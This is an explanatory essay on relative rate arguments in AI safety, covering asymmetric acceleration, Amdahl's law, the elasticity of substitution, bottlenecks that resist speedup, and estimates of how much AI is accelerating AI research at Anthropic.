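# Relative rate arguments in AI safety, and which processes resist being sped up

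## What is a relative rate argument?

A relative rate argument is one whose conclusion depends on one process speeding up more than another. Such arguments are common in AI safety, where people use them to reach opposite conclusions. Some fear that AI will advance faster than the laws and checks that keep technology safe, while others expect slow-moving institutions to hold AI back.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this version of history, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff that brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war,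 falls in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations and later wrote that if the group had had to decide within twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's guess, but he was in a good position to make it.

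The danger arises when some processes speed up while others stay at their old pace, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. If Kennedy, Khrushchev, their advisers and their ships had all run ten times faster too, 31 hours would have allowed as much thought and as many messages as thirteen days, and the crisis would have ended as it did. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that if every historical process sped up equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. But people do not think, talk or learn ten times faster because the technology around them improves ten times faster, and many political institutions keep to fixed schedules.

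MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe an equivalent case, in which technology advances at its historical speed over the full hundred years, but every human is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. That is about a tenth of a normal waking day, so people have about a tenth of the time to understand each new weapon or crisis. They claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, even with help from very capable AI advisers. They do not claim that such a world would be worse overall than one with ordinary progress.

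Research done by AI could grow much faster than research done by humans. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A model becomes an agent when it carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little supervision. A company can run many copies of one model at once. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the efficiency of running models was rising about tenfold a year and the hardware available to run them about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of running copies at a given level of ability grow about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI research effort ever matched the human total and kept growing 25-fold a year, it would soon be far larger.

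These figures measure effort, and discoveries may not increase in proportion, because one slow step can hold back a whole process. The authors expect mathematics and computer science to gain more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

### The argument in premises

Without the history, the argument has this form:

1. AI speeds up process A.
2. AI does not speed up process B, or speeds it up much less.
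3. The outcome depends on how fast A runs relative to B.
4. Therefore AI changes the outcome.

Premise 3 needs more care than it usually gets, because a difference in speed does not always change which technology arrives first. Suppose that, at the old pace, a dangerous technology is ten years away and a defence against it is four years away. If AI doubles the speed of work on the dangerous technology and does nothing for the defence, the dangerous technology arrives after five years, still a year later than the defence. If AI triples the speed, it arrives after three years and four months, eight months before the defence.

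The general condition is short. Let T_A and T_B be the times that the danger and the defence would need at the old pace, and let s_A and s_B be their speedup factors, meaning how many times faster each runs with AI's help. The defence arrives first as long as

s_A / s_B < T_A / T_B.

Equal speedups cancel out on the left, which is the thought experiment's point about uniform acceleration. A safeguard with a long head start can also arrive first even if the danger is sped up a good deal more, so anyone who argues from relative rates to disaster needs to estimate both the head start and the speeds. Equal speedups do shorten the calendar time between the two arrivals. If both are sped up threefold, the six-year gap in the example becomes two years, which matters if people need that time for something AI cannot speed up.

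Some outcomes get worse gradually, with no single ratio of rates at which they fail. In the compressed missile crisis, for example, the less time there is to think, the worse the decision gets.

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart (2024) give an explicit version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction). In their version, AI may produce very rapid change, and faster change leaves people less control, because people need time to make choices that are better than random. Events could become so fast that humans play almost no part in them, and a future that humans do not steer is likely to be bad by human standards. They compare this to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car covers before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes do not help a driver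 who has no time to press them.

The same paper lists objections to premises 1, 2 and 3. AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have, which would weaken premise 1. AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, which counts against premise 2. It is unclear how much deliberate steering affects whether a civilisation survives, and if the effect is small, premise 3 fails. The objection to premise 2 is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure how much faster a particular check or defence becomes with AI's help. The objection to premise 3 is harder to test because nobody can rerun a civilisation without steering.

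### Brake or safeguard

The same premises can be reassuring or alarming, depending on what the slow process does. If the danger cannot arise without the slow process, the slowness delays the danger and gives people more time. If the slow process is a safeguard against the danger, the slowness leaves people exposed.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the argument to explain why AI should change the economy slowly. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that this spread can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change. Their main precedent is electricity, whose benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's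 first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories before electric motors paid off. They also contrast the game-playing program AlphaZero, which mastered its games in a few hours of play against itself, with self-driving cars, which went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement over more than two decades because mistakes on real roads injure people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that their conclusion holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from its deployment. They also cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. These figures are more than two years old and hours of use can rise quickly, so the argument has to rest mostly on the longer record of electricity.

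Others draw an alarming conclusion from the same record. The economist Anton Korinek helped to organise the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. Korinek, who was on leave at the AI company Anthropic at the time, said that steam, electricity and computers "each gave societies decades to adapt" and that AI may give them only a few years. Both sides accept that institutions adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will mostly delay the upheaval, while Korinek thinks it may not, which would leave society unprepared. The statement is a warning from experts and contains no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

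A slow process is a brake if the fast process can't go ahead without it, and a lagging safeguard if the fast process can. A company that wants to sell an AI medical device in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, so a slow regulator delays the device. A criminal who buys a ready-made AI hacking tool on an underground market doesn't need a regulator's approval, so slow law arrives late. The same law can therefore be a brake on one use of AI and a lagging safeguard against another. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance is strongest where AI can do harm only through hospitals, firms or courts. It is weaker where a developer could do harm by using a model internally, before any customer has adopted it.

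The alarming version of the argument also applies to AI research itself. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research makes them behave as intended or shows whether they do. Much safety research concerns alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people want. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, developers may build powerful systems before they know how to align them. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs an international expert review of AI risks, described a similar gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards".

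### Where the idea comes from

Concern about relative speeds is older than today's AI models. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that banning a technology is difficult. If it is feasible and profitable, some country or company will probably develop it, and for something like a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural environment, a single breach of a ban might be fatal. But governments and funders have some influence over how fast and in what order technologies develop. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this means hastening vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom considered advances that help attack and defence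 equally to be neutral for security, except when countries one trusts make them.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea in 2012. According to the research group Convergence Analysis, they thought a good outcome from AI also depended on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value, which are not really technologies. They called their version differential intellectual progress and applied it to AI, arguing that progress on safety should outpace progress on capability so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones. The essayist Brian Tomasik used the term in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* and extended it to faster progress in social science relative to technology as a whole.

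In *On progress and prosperity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014) asked whether faster progress in general is good for the distant future. The usual argument is that progress has made life better and society more able to cope with its problems, so more progress should do the same. Christiano accepts this for the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred, but not for much longer periods, because growth has to level off. He borrows a calculation from the economist Robin Hanson showing that if growth continued at 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10^140 times as much as all of modern society. People in the far future will live after progress has leveled off, whether it was fast or slow. If the world of 1900 had arrived in 1800, the nineteenth century would have been more pleasant,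 and then the same things would have happened a hundred years earlier.

Christiano argues that faster progress would do little to make people better prepared for whatever goes wrong. In his view, people create nearly all the problems that could permanently change human affairs, so faster progress brings those problems forward almost as much as it brings forward the means of solving them. The far future therefore depends on how fast people create problems relative to how fast they solve them.

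Natural hazards are the exception, since the frequency of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Here the relative rate argument favours speed, because a faster civilisation spends fewer years exposed before it can defend itself. Christiano considers the yearly risk too small to matter much. But a yearly chance of 0.01 percent adds up to nearly 10 percent over a thousand years, so the strength of his reply depends on how long humanity would otherwise remain vulnerable.

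The philosopher Toby Ord reached a related conclusion in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Ord argues that whether advancing progress is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, faster progress means more years at a high level of development, but if the end comes earlier by the same amount, those extra years disappear. Since nobody knows which is true, Ord suggests either finding out more or putting more effort into some kinds of progress than others.

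That advice assumes that people can tell which kinds of technology reduce risk. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that they often can. A seemingly defensive technology such as a missile shield may make a country more willing to strike first, because it has less reason to fear retaliation. Informed people also disagree about brain-computer interfaces, which might help humans keep pace with AI or give companies and governments some control over individual minds. Nielsen's most telling example comes from Bostrom's own 2002 paper, which counted superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) among the technologies worth hastening. Bostrom made a relative rate argument that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and the defences against them. Nielsen points out that this holds only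 if superintelligence helps the defenders at least as much as the attackers.

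## When does one slow step hold back the whole?

AI rarely speeds up every part of a job. Code that used to take a programmer days may now take minutes, but the wait for a colleague to review it may be as long as before. To compare the speeds of two processes, we therefore need to know how speeding up some steps changes the speed of the whole.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time at the old pace, and AI can help with steps that take up a fraction f of it. If AI makes those steps s times faster, they now take f/s, while the other steps still take 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

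speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who used the reasoning to argue against building fast computers out of many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing work moved and organised data. That share had barely changed in ten years, and these instructions seemed to have to run one at a time, so extra processors wouldn't speed them up. A specialised machine might halve the share, but Amdahl thought cutting it by two-thirds was very unlikely. These instructions alone would limit such a machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

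Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the law to chip design. In a 100-day project, engineers might spend 20 days writing the design and 80 days checking it and getting it accepted. If AI writes the design 20 times faster, the 20 days shrink to one and the project takes 81 days, a speedup of 1.23. Even if AI wrote the design instantly, the other 80 days of work would remain, limiting the speedup to 1.25. Wang chose the 20 percent share for illustration, and real projects may differ.

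Now suppose AI can help with 90 of the 100 days and makes that work 100 times faster. The project takes 10.9 days, a speedup of 9.2, and nearly all of that time is the ten days AI can't shorten. Doubling the AI's speed again would save less than half a day, while halving the slow part would save five days and raise the speedup to about 17. The speedup is also very sensitive to f, the fraction of the work AI can help with, when f is close to 1. If AI could help with 99 days instead of 90, the speedup would be about 50, so saying that AI does "nearly all" of a job is consistent with a wide range of speedups.

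The same sum works for any number of steps. Wang divides a chip project into design, checking, physical layout, manufacturing and testing of the finished chip, and assumes that AI makes design four times faster, checking twice as fast and manufacturing only 3 percent faster. With assumed shares of time for each stage and some added paperwork, the whole project becomes 1.47 times faster. But the times can't simply be added when steps overlap, because the longest chain of dependent steps then determines the finishing date. If a laboratory test takes 80 days and someone writes a report in 20 of those days, writing it faster doesn't shorten the project.

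### When the proportions can change

Amdahl's law assumes that people still do every step after the speedup, and in the same proportion to the others.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described a case where sequential work limited speedup far less than Amdahl's formula implied. At Sandia National Laboratories, a team ran three engineering simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was sequential, so the formula would give speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team measured 1,016 to 1,021. The engineers had used the computer for larger problems, with finer grids and more time steps. This increased the work that the processors could share, while loading the program and other sequential steps took about as long as before.

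The two formulas are mathematically equivalent, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out, and the dispute came from misunderstanding what each one describes. A forecaster who wants the same weather forecast sooner should expect Amdahl's result, while one who wants the most detailed forecast possible by tomorrow morning may get Gustafson's. The paper also stresses that Amdahl's law requires the old and new methods to take the same total number of steps, so it doesn't apply if someone finds a method with fewer steps.

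People also change the mix of their work when one part becomes cheaper. If AI makes writing code a hundred times cheaper while experiments stay expensive, a research group can simulate its ideas first and run only the most promising experiments. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Economists usually write it as σ.

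A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, turns σ into a prediction. Let x and y be the amounts of two inputs, each equal to 1 at the start and each with the same weight. Then

output = (½x^r + ½y^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose AI raises x to 100 and leaves y at 1. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, and output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. If σ is 2, then r is ½, and output is (5 + 0.5)², or about 30. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(xy), and output is 10.

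| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one input rises 100-fold | Output when it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

The same hundredfold improvement in one input barely doubles output in one case and multiplies it by thirty in another. If the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, although output may still rise much less than the improved input does.

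Amdahl's law also gives 1.98 when f is a half and s is 100, but it applies to a worker who does both steps in turn and uses any time saved on the fast step to do more of the slow one. The figures in the table apply when inputs don't move between steps. If one team in a bicycle factory makes frames and another makes wheels, making frames faster yields no extra bicycles unless some of the frame-makers start making wheels.

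*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with both kinds of adjustment. If AI can do a share *a* of the research tasks, computing power is unlimited, and all the human researchers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most (1/(1 − *a*))^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the humans produced alone. With σ at 0 this is Amdahl's ceiling, which is twofold if AI does half of the tasks and tenfold if it does nine-tenths. With σ at 0.5 the ceilings become fourfold and a hundredfold. Once AI does most of the work, a small change in the assumption about substitution can therefore greatly change the estimated speedup.

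### Weak links in the economy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use this kind of formula to ask how much AI could speed up economic growth. They model the economy as a combination of many tasks with an elasticity below 1. Slow tasks then act as weak links, and growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The model builds on William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become so cheap that people spend a growing share of their money on other things.

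In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines end up doing almost everything, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of national income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and therefore expensive.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI made all the work now done by software infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, and at an elasticity of 0.5 output would rise by about 2 percent. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. The calculation leaves the remaining work unchanged, so the gain would be larger if the people whose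 work AI had taken over moved to tasks it couldn't do.

Jones and Tonetti favour an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between individual tasks should be no higher than that. Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of income going to computers, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even as computing power became vastly more plentiful. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

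However, automating a weak link can stop it from holding back the whole. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgments of what share of tasks machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti rightly call this a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

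The growth projections for AI vary widely. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) challenges the assumption that those last links will hold for decades. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work around 2030. After that, the limits on growth would be things like energy, not a shortage of human labour. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep doing some jobs, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring an old building, for several decades. The two sides can accept the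 same formula and still expect different growth, because they disagree about which tasks will stay human and for how long.

Better measurement of σ would not fully settle this. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to a forecast in which remote work easily substitutes for other work, argues that today's elasticity can't show whether a bottleneck exists. Present-day estimates come from modest changes in the mix of work, but a hundredfold change could run into tasks that nothing else can replace. For AI research, even today's σ is uncertain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that an attempt to estimate how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other in that field was inconclusive.

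Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a bottleneck can stay hidden at first. Suppose an AI system needs two procedures, its total compute use is the sum of theirs, and AI research improves only the second. While the two use the same amount of compute, making the second 1 percent more efficient makes the whole about half a percent more efficient. Once the second is nine times as efficient as the first, another 1 percent adds only a tenth of a percent. The result is a growth spurt that fades, so extrapolating from its early months would overestimate later growth.

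### Races between a danger and a safeguard

A safeguard's head start can make up for a smaller speedup, but only up to a point. Suppose that without AI, a dangerous technology would arrive in six years and its safeguard in four. If AI speeds up the technology fourfold and the safeguard twofold, the technology arrives after a year and a half and the safeguard after two years, which leaves six months without protection. The safeguard would need to be sped up more than about 2.67 times to arrive first.

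Amdahl's law implies that more AI can't always close such a gap. Suppose half of the safeguard's four years is spent on a step that AI can't shorten, such as waiting to see whether a treatment has late side effects. Then AI can at most double the safeguard's speed, so it would still take at least two years. People could still protect themselves by finding a way around the wait, starting it sooner, or keeping the danger's speedup below threefold.

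Rates can also change during a race. Suppose the danger starts at its old pace and doubles its speed every year, while the safeguard gets its twofold speedup immediately. The safeguard is ready after two years, when the danger has completed only about 4.3 of its six years of work. The danger arrives a little over four months later, moving more than five times as fast as it did at the start. Which one finishes first depends on average speed over the whole race, so a high speed near the end may come too late to matter.

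Weak links may also slow safeguards more than dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring forward its risks, because a useful system needs all of its links to work, while an attacker only has to break one. An AI that excels at software engineering may be unable to run a financial system, but someone could use it to hack one. Estimates of σ from ordinary production may therefore overstate how much bottlenecks hold back deliberate harm.

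When AI keeps producing work that people must review, the backlog grows for as long as the work arrives faster than people can check it.

### Why some processes resist being sped up

Some steps have to follow one another because each needs the result of the one before. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare easy Sudoku puzzles, where several squares can be filled in independently, with a hard one where each square depends on the others. The total computation may be the same, but extra processors help only with the easy puzzles. They argue that predicting the paths of many colliding particles is hard in the same way, though particular instances may still divide into parallel parts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Running an AI on a faster chip shortens the time it needs for a truly sequential chain of steps, but running a thousand copies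 of it does not.

Faster computation does not directly shorten physical steps such as manufacturing. Wang cites an industry figure from 2021 of about 12 weeks to manufacture a chip wafer, and 14 to 20 weeks for the most advanced processes. Companies have sped up some of the calculations done before manufacturing by a factor of 40 to 60, but the wafers still have to go through the factory. AI can save manufacturing time indirectly by catching design mistakes, because fixing a faulty chip means going through the factory again.

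Human thought is another limit, as the compressed missile crisis illustrated. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI can summarise a long document, but somebody still has to understand the summary and judge it. This limit lasts only as long as people make these decisions, and a company that lets AI choose its hypotheses removes the human judgement along with the delay.

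Elections, annual budgets and court terms follow the calendar, so working harder does not bring them forward. If a committee meets once a year, finishing a proposal a week earlier may save a whole year by meeting the deadline, or it may save nothing. Governments can sometimes change the schedule, for instance by calling an emergency session.

When equipment is scarce, work waits in a queue. Wang warns that AI can generate more chip designs than the available computers, software licences and engineers can check. The number of designs that pass can then fall even as the number of candidates rises. Money eases some shortages, but a new laboratory or chip factory takes time to build.

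Other processes can't proceed without consent from a patient, a landowner, a regulator or an electorate. Better explanations may help people decide sooner, but someone hurried into agreeing hasn't had a fair chance to refuse, so rushing people too much defeats the purpose of asking them. They may also refuse, and then faster work elsewhere doesn't move the project forward.

These causes often occur together. In a drug trial, volunteers have to consent, an ethics committee meets on set dates, the drug acts over months, and doctors have to interpret the results. Even if AI found every volunteer in a day, the trial would still last at least as long as the drug takes to act.

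### Three tests for a slow process

People who make relative rate arguments often call a process slow without showing that it is slow or will stay slow. Three questions help check such a claim.

A useful measurement of a process's speed covers the whole process, including the waiting. A permit may take a year because the assessment takes a year, or because the application waits in a queue for eleven months, and the second delay is much easier to remove. Speedups should also be measured over the whole process. Wang reports that the chip-design company Synopsys announced that it had reached a checked design up to 50 times faster in one demonstration, while its competitor Cadence cut one checking loop from five weeks to less than a day. Neither figure measures how much sooner a finished chip arrives.

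A slow step holds back the whole only while people cannot skip or replace it. Amdahl conceded that computer designers had overcome one bottleneck after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. But skipping a step can take more time than it saves. Suppose a check takes two weeks, and without it one chip in four needs a second manufacturing run of twelve weeks. Skipping the check saves two weeks but adds an average of three. If the check protects other people, a developer in a hurry may skip it anyway, because a mistake would harm someone else.

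A process that was slow in 2023 may no longer be slow, and AI has begun to help with many of the steps that people treat as fixed. The Cadence example was a checking step, the kind of work that Wang's example held constant. If AI also doubled the speed of the 80 days of checking in Wang's example, the project would take 41 days instead of 81, and the speedup would be 2.4 instead of 1.23.

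## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is the fast process in most relative rate arguments, so nearly all of them depend on how much AI speeds it up. Published figures range from no noticeable speedup to twelvefold, largely because people measure different things. For example, AI might let a researcher write code eight times faster while their company's models improve only twice as fast, since research also takes thinking, experiments and waiting for results.

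One common yardstick is the length of task that AI models can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, collects software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then finds each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a four-hour time horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled person four hours. Using METR's data, Tadepalli estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubles every four to seven months. It grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. Going from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one would be a 1.75-fold acceleration, but we can't tell from the trend alone how much of it AI caused.

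### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at how much AI itself contributes to AI research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use, and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

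The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company's previous estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. The results for public models alone are also consistent with Anthropic having made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

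Other ways of analysing the scores give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. The best models are also getting close to full marks on many of Anthropic's tests, and METR is unsure how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

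METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a part when it began in late 2025.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published scores support the claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but readers have to rely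 largely on METR's word that AI is the main cause.

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

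In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic wrote in its amended S-1, a securities filing, that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

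### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace at which a company's models improve, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

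Companies can improve models by training them with more computing power or by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, and total progress then doubles from 1 to 2. Training compute still contributes 1/3, so the contribution from methods must rise from 2/3 to 5/3, a 2.5-fold increase. If methods used to supply half, their contribution must triple. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

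Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1. The rate at which researchers find improvements is then proportional to the square root of their labour multiplied by the square root of their computing power. If experiments get only the computing power they would have had anyway, finding improvements twice as fast takes four times the labour, and finding them three times as fast takes nine times the labour.

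The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. In the past, hiring more people and buying more chips made up for this. If progress doubles in speed, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as fast, while hiring continues much as before. AI then has to contribute more and more to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra therefore estimates that the current uplift is perhaps tenfold, but thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

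A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth far more than ten times as many researchers. It is as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day outside the company, thinking, reading and talking ten times faster. This also shortens work that has to be done in sequence.

The result is sensitive to how much labour matters compared with experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experimental computing power 0.45, while Cotra gives each 0.5. With the essay's exponents, doubling the overall pace requires a 5.3-fold uplift if methods supply two-thirds of progress. The essay also treats labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 as somewhat plausible, which would require uplifts of about 3.7 and 21.

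Anthropic once implied a much higher requirement. When it released a preview of Mythos in April 2026, staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research considered this estimate far too high. It also doubted the fourfold gain and guessed that the real uplift at the time was about 1.55x. Employees who would need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI are not necessarily four times as productive with it, because without AI they would have chosen different tasks.

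### Estimating uplift from code

The uplift can also be estimated from the amount of code written. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, does this using Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI does nothing for the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, the uplift is 8 to the power of one-half, or about 2.8.

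The answer hardly changes if the elasticity is different. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding much more than eight times faster, and the time saved would go into other research. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller coding speedup would produce the same amount of code.

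| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa thinks the first row is implausible, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 percent of their time coding. With an elasticity of zero, code output could not even have tripled. The elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy therefore looks too low for code in AI research, if the extra code is as useful as the old.

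That proviso is the weak point of the estimate, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. A further adjustment, for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

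Researchers may also produce code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. People at METR have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such code has some value, but far less per line. If AI code were twice as long as necessary and half of what remained were worthless, the eightfold increase in code would be only a twofold increase in useful code, and the uplift would be only 1.4.

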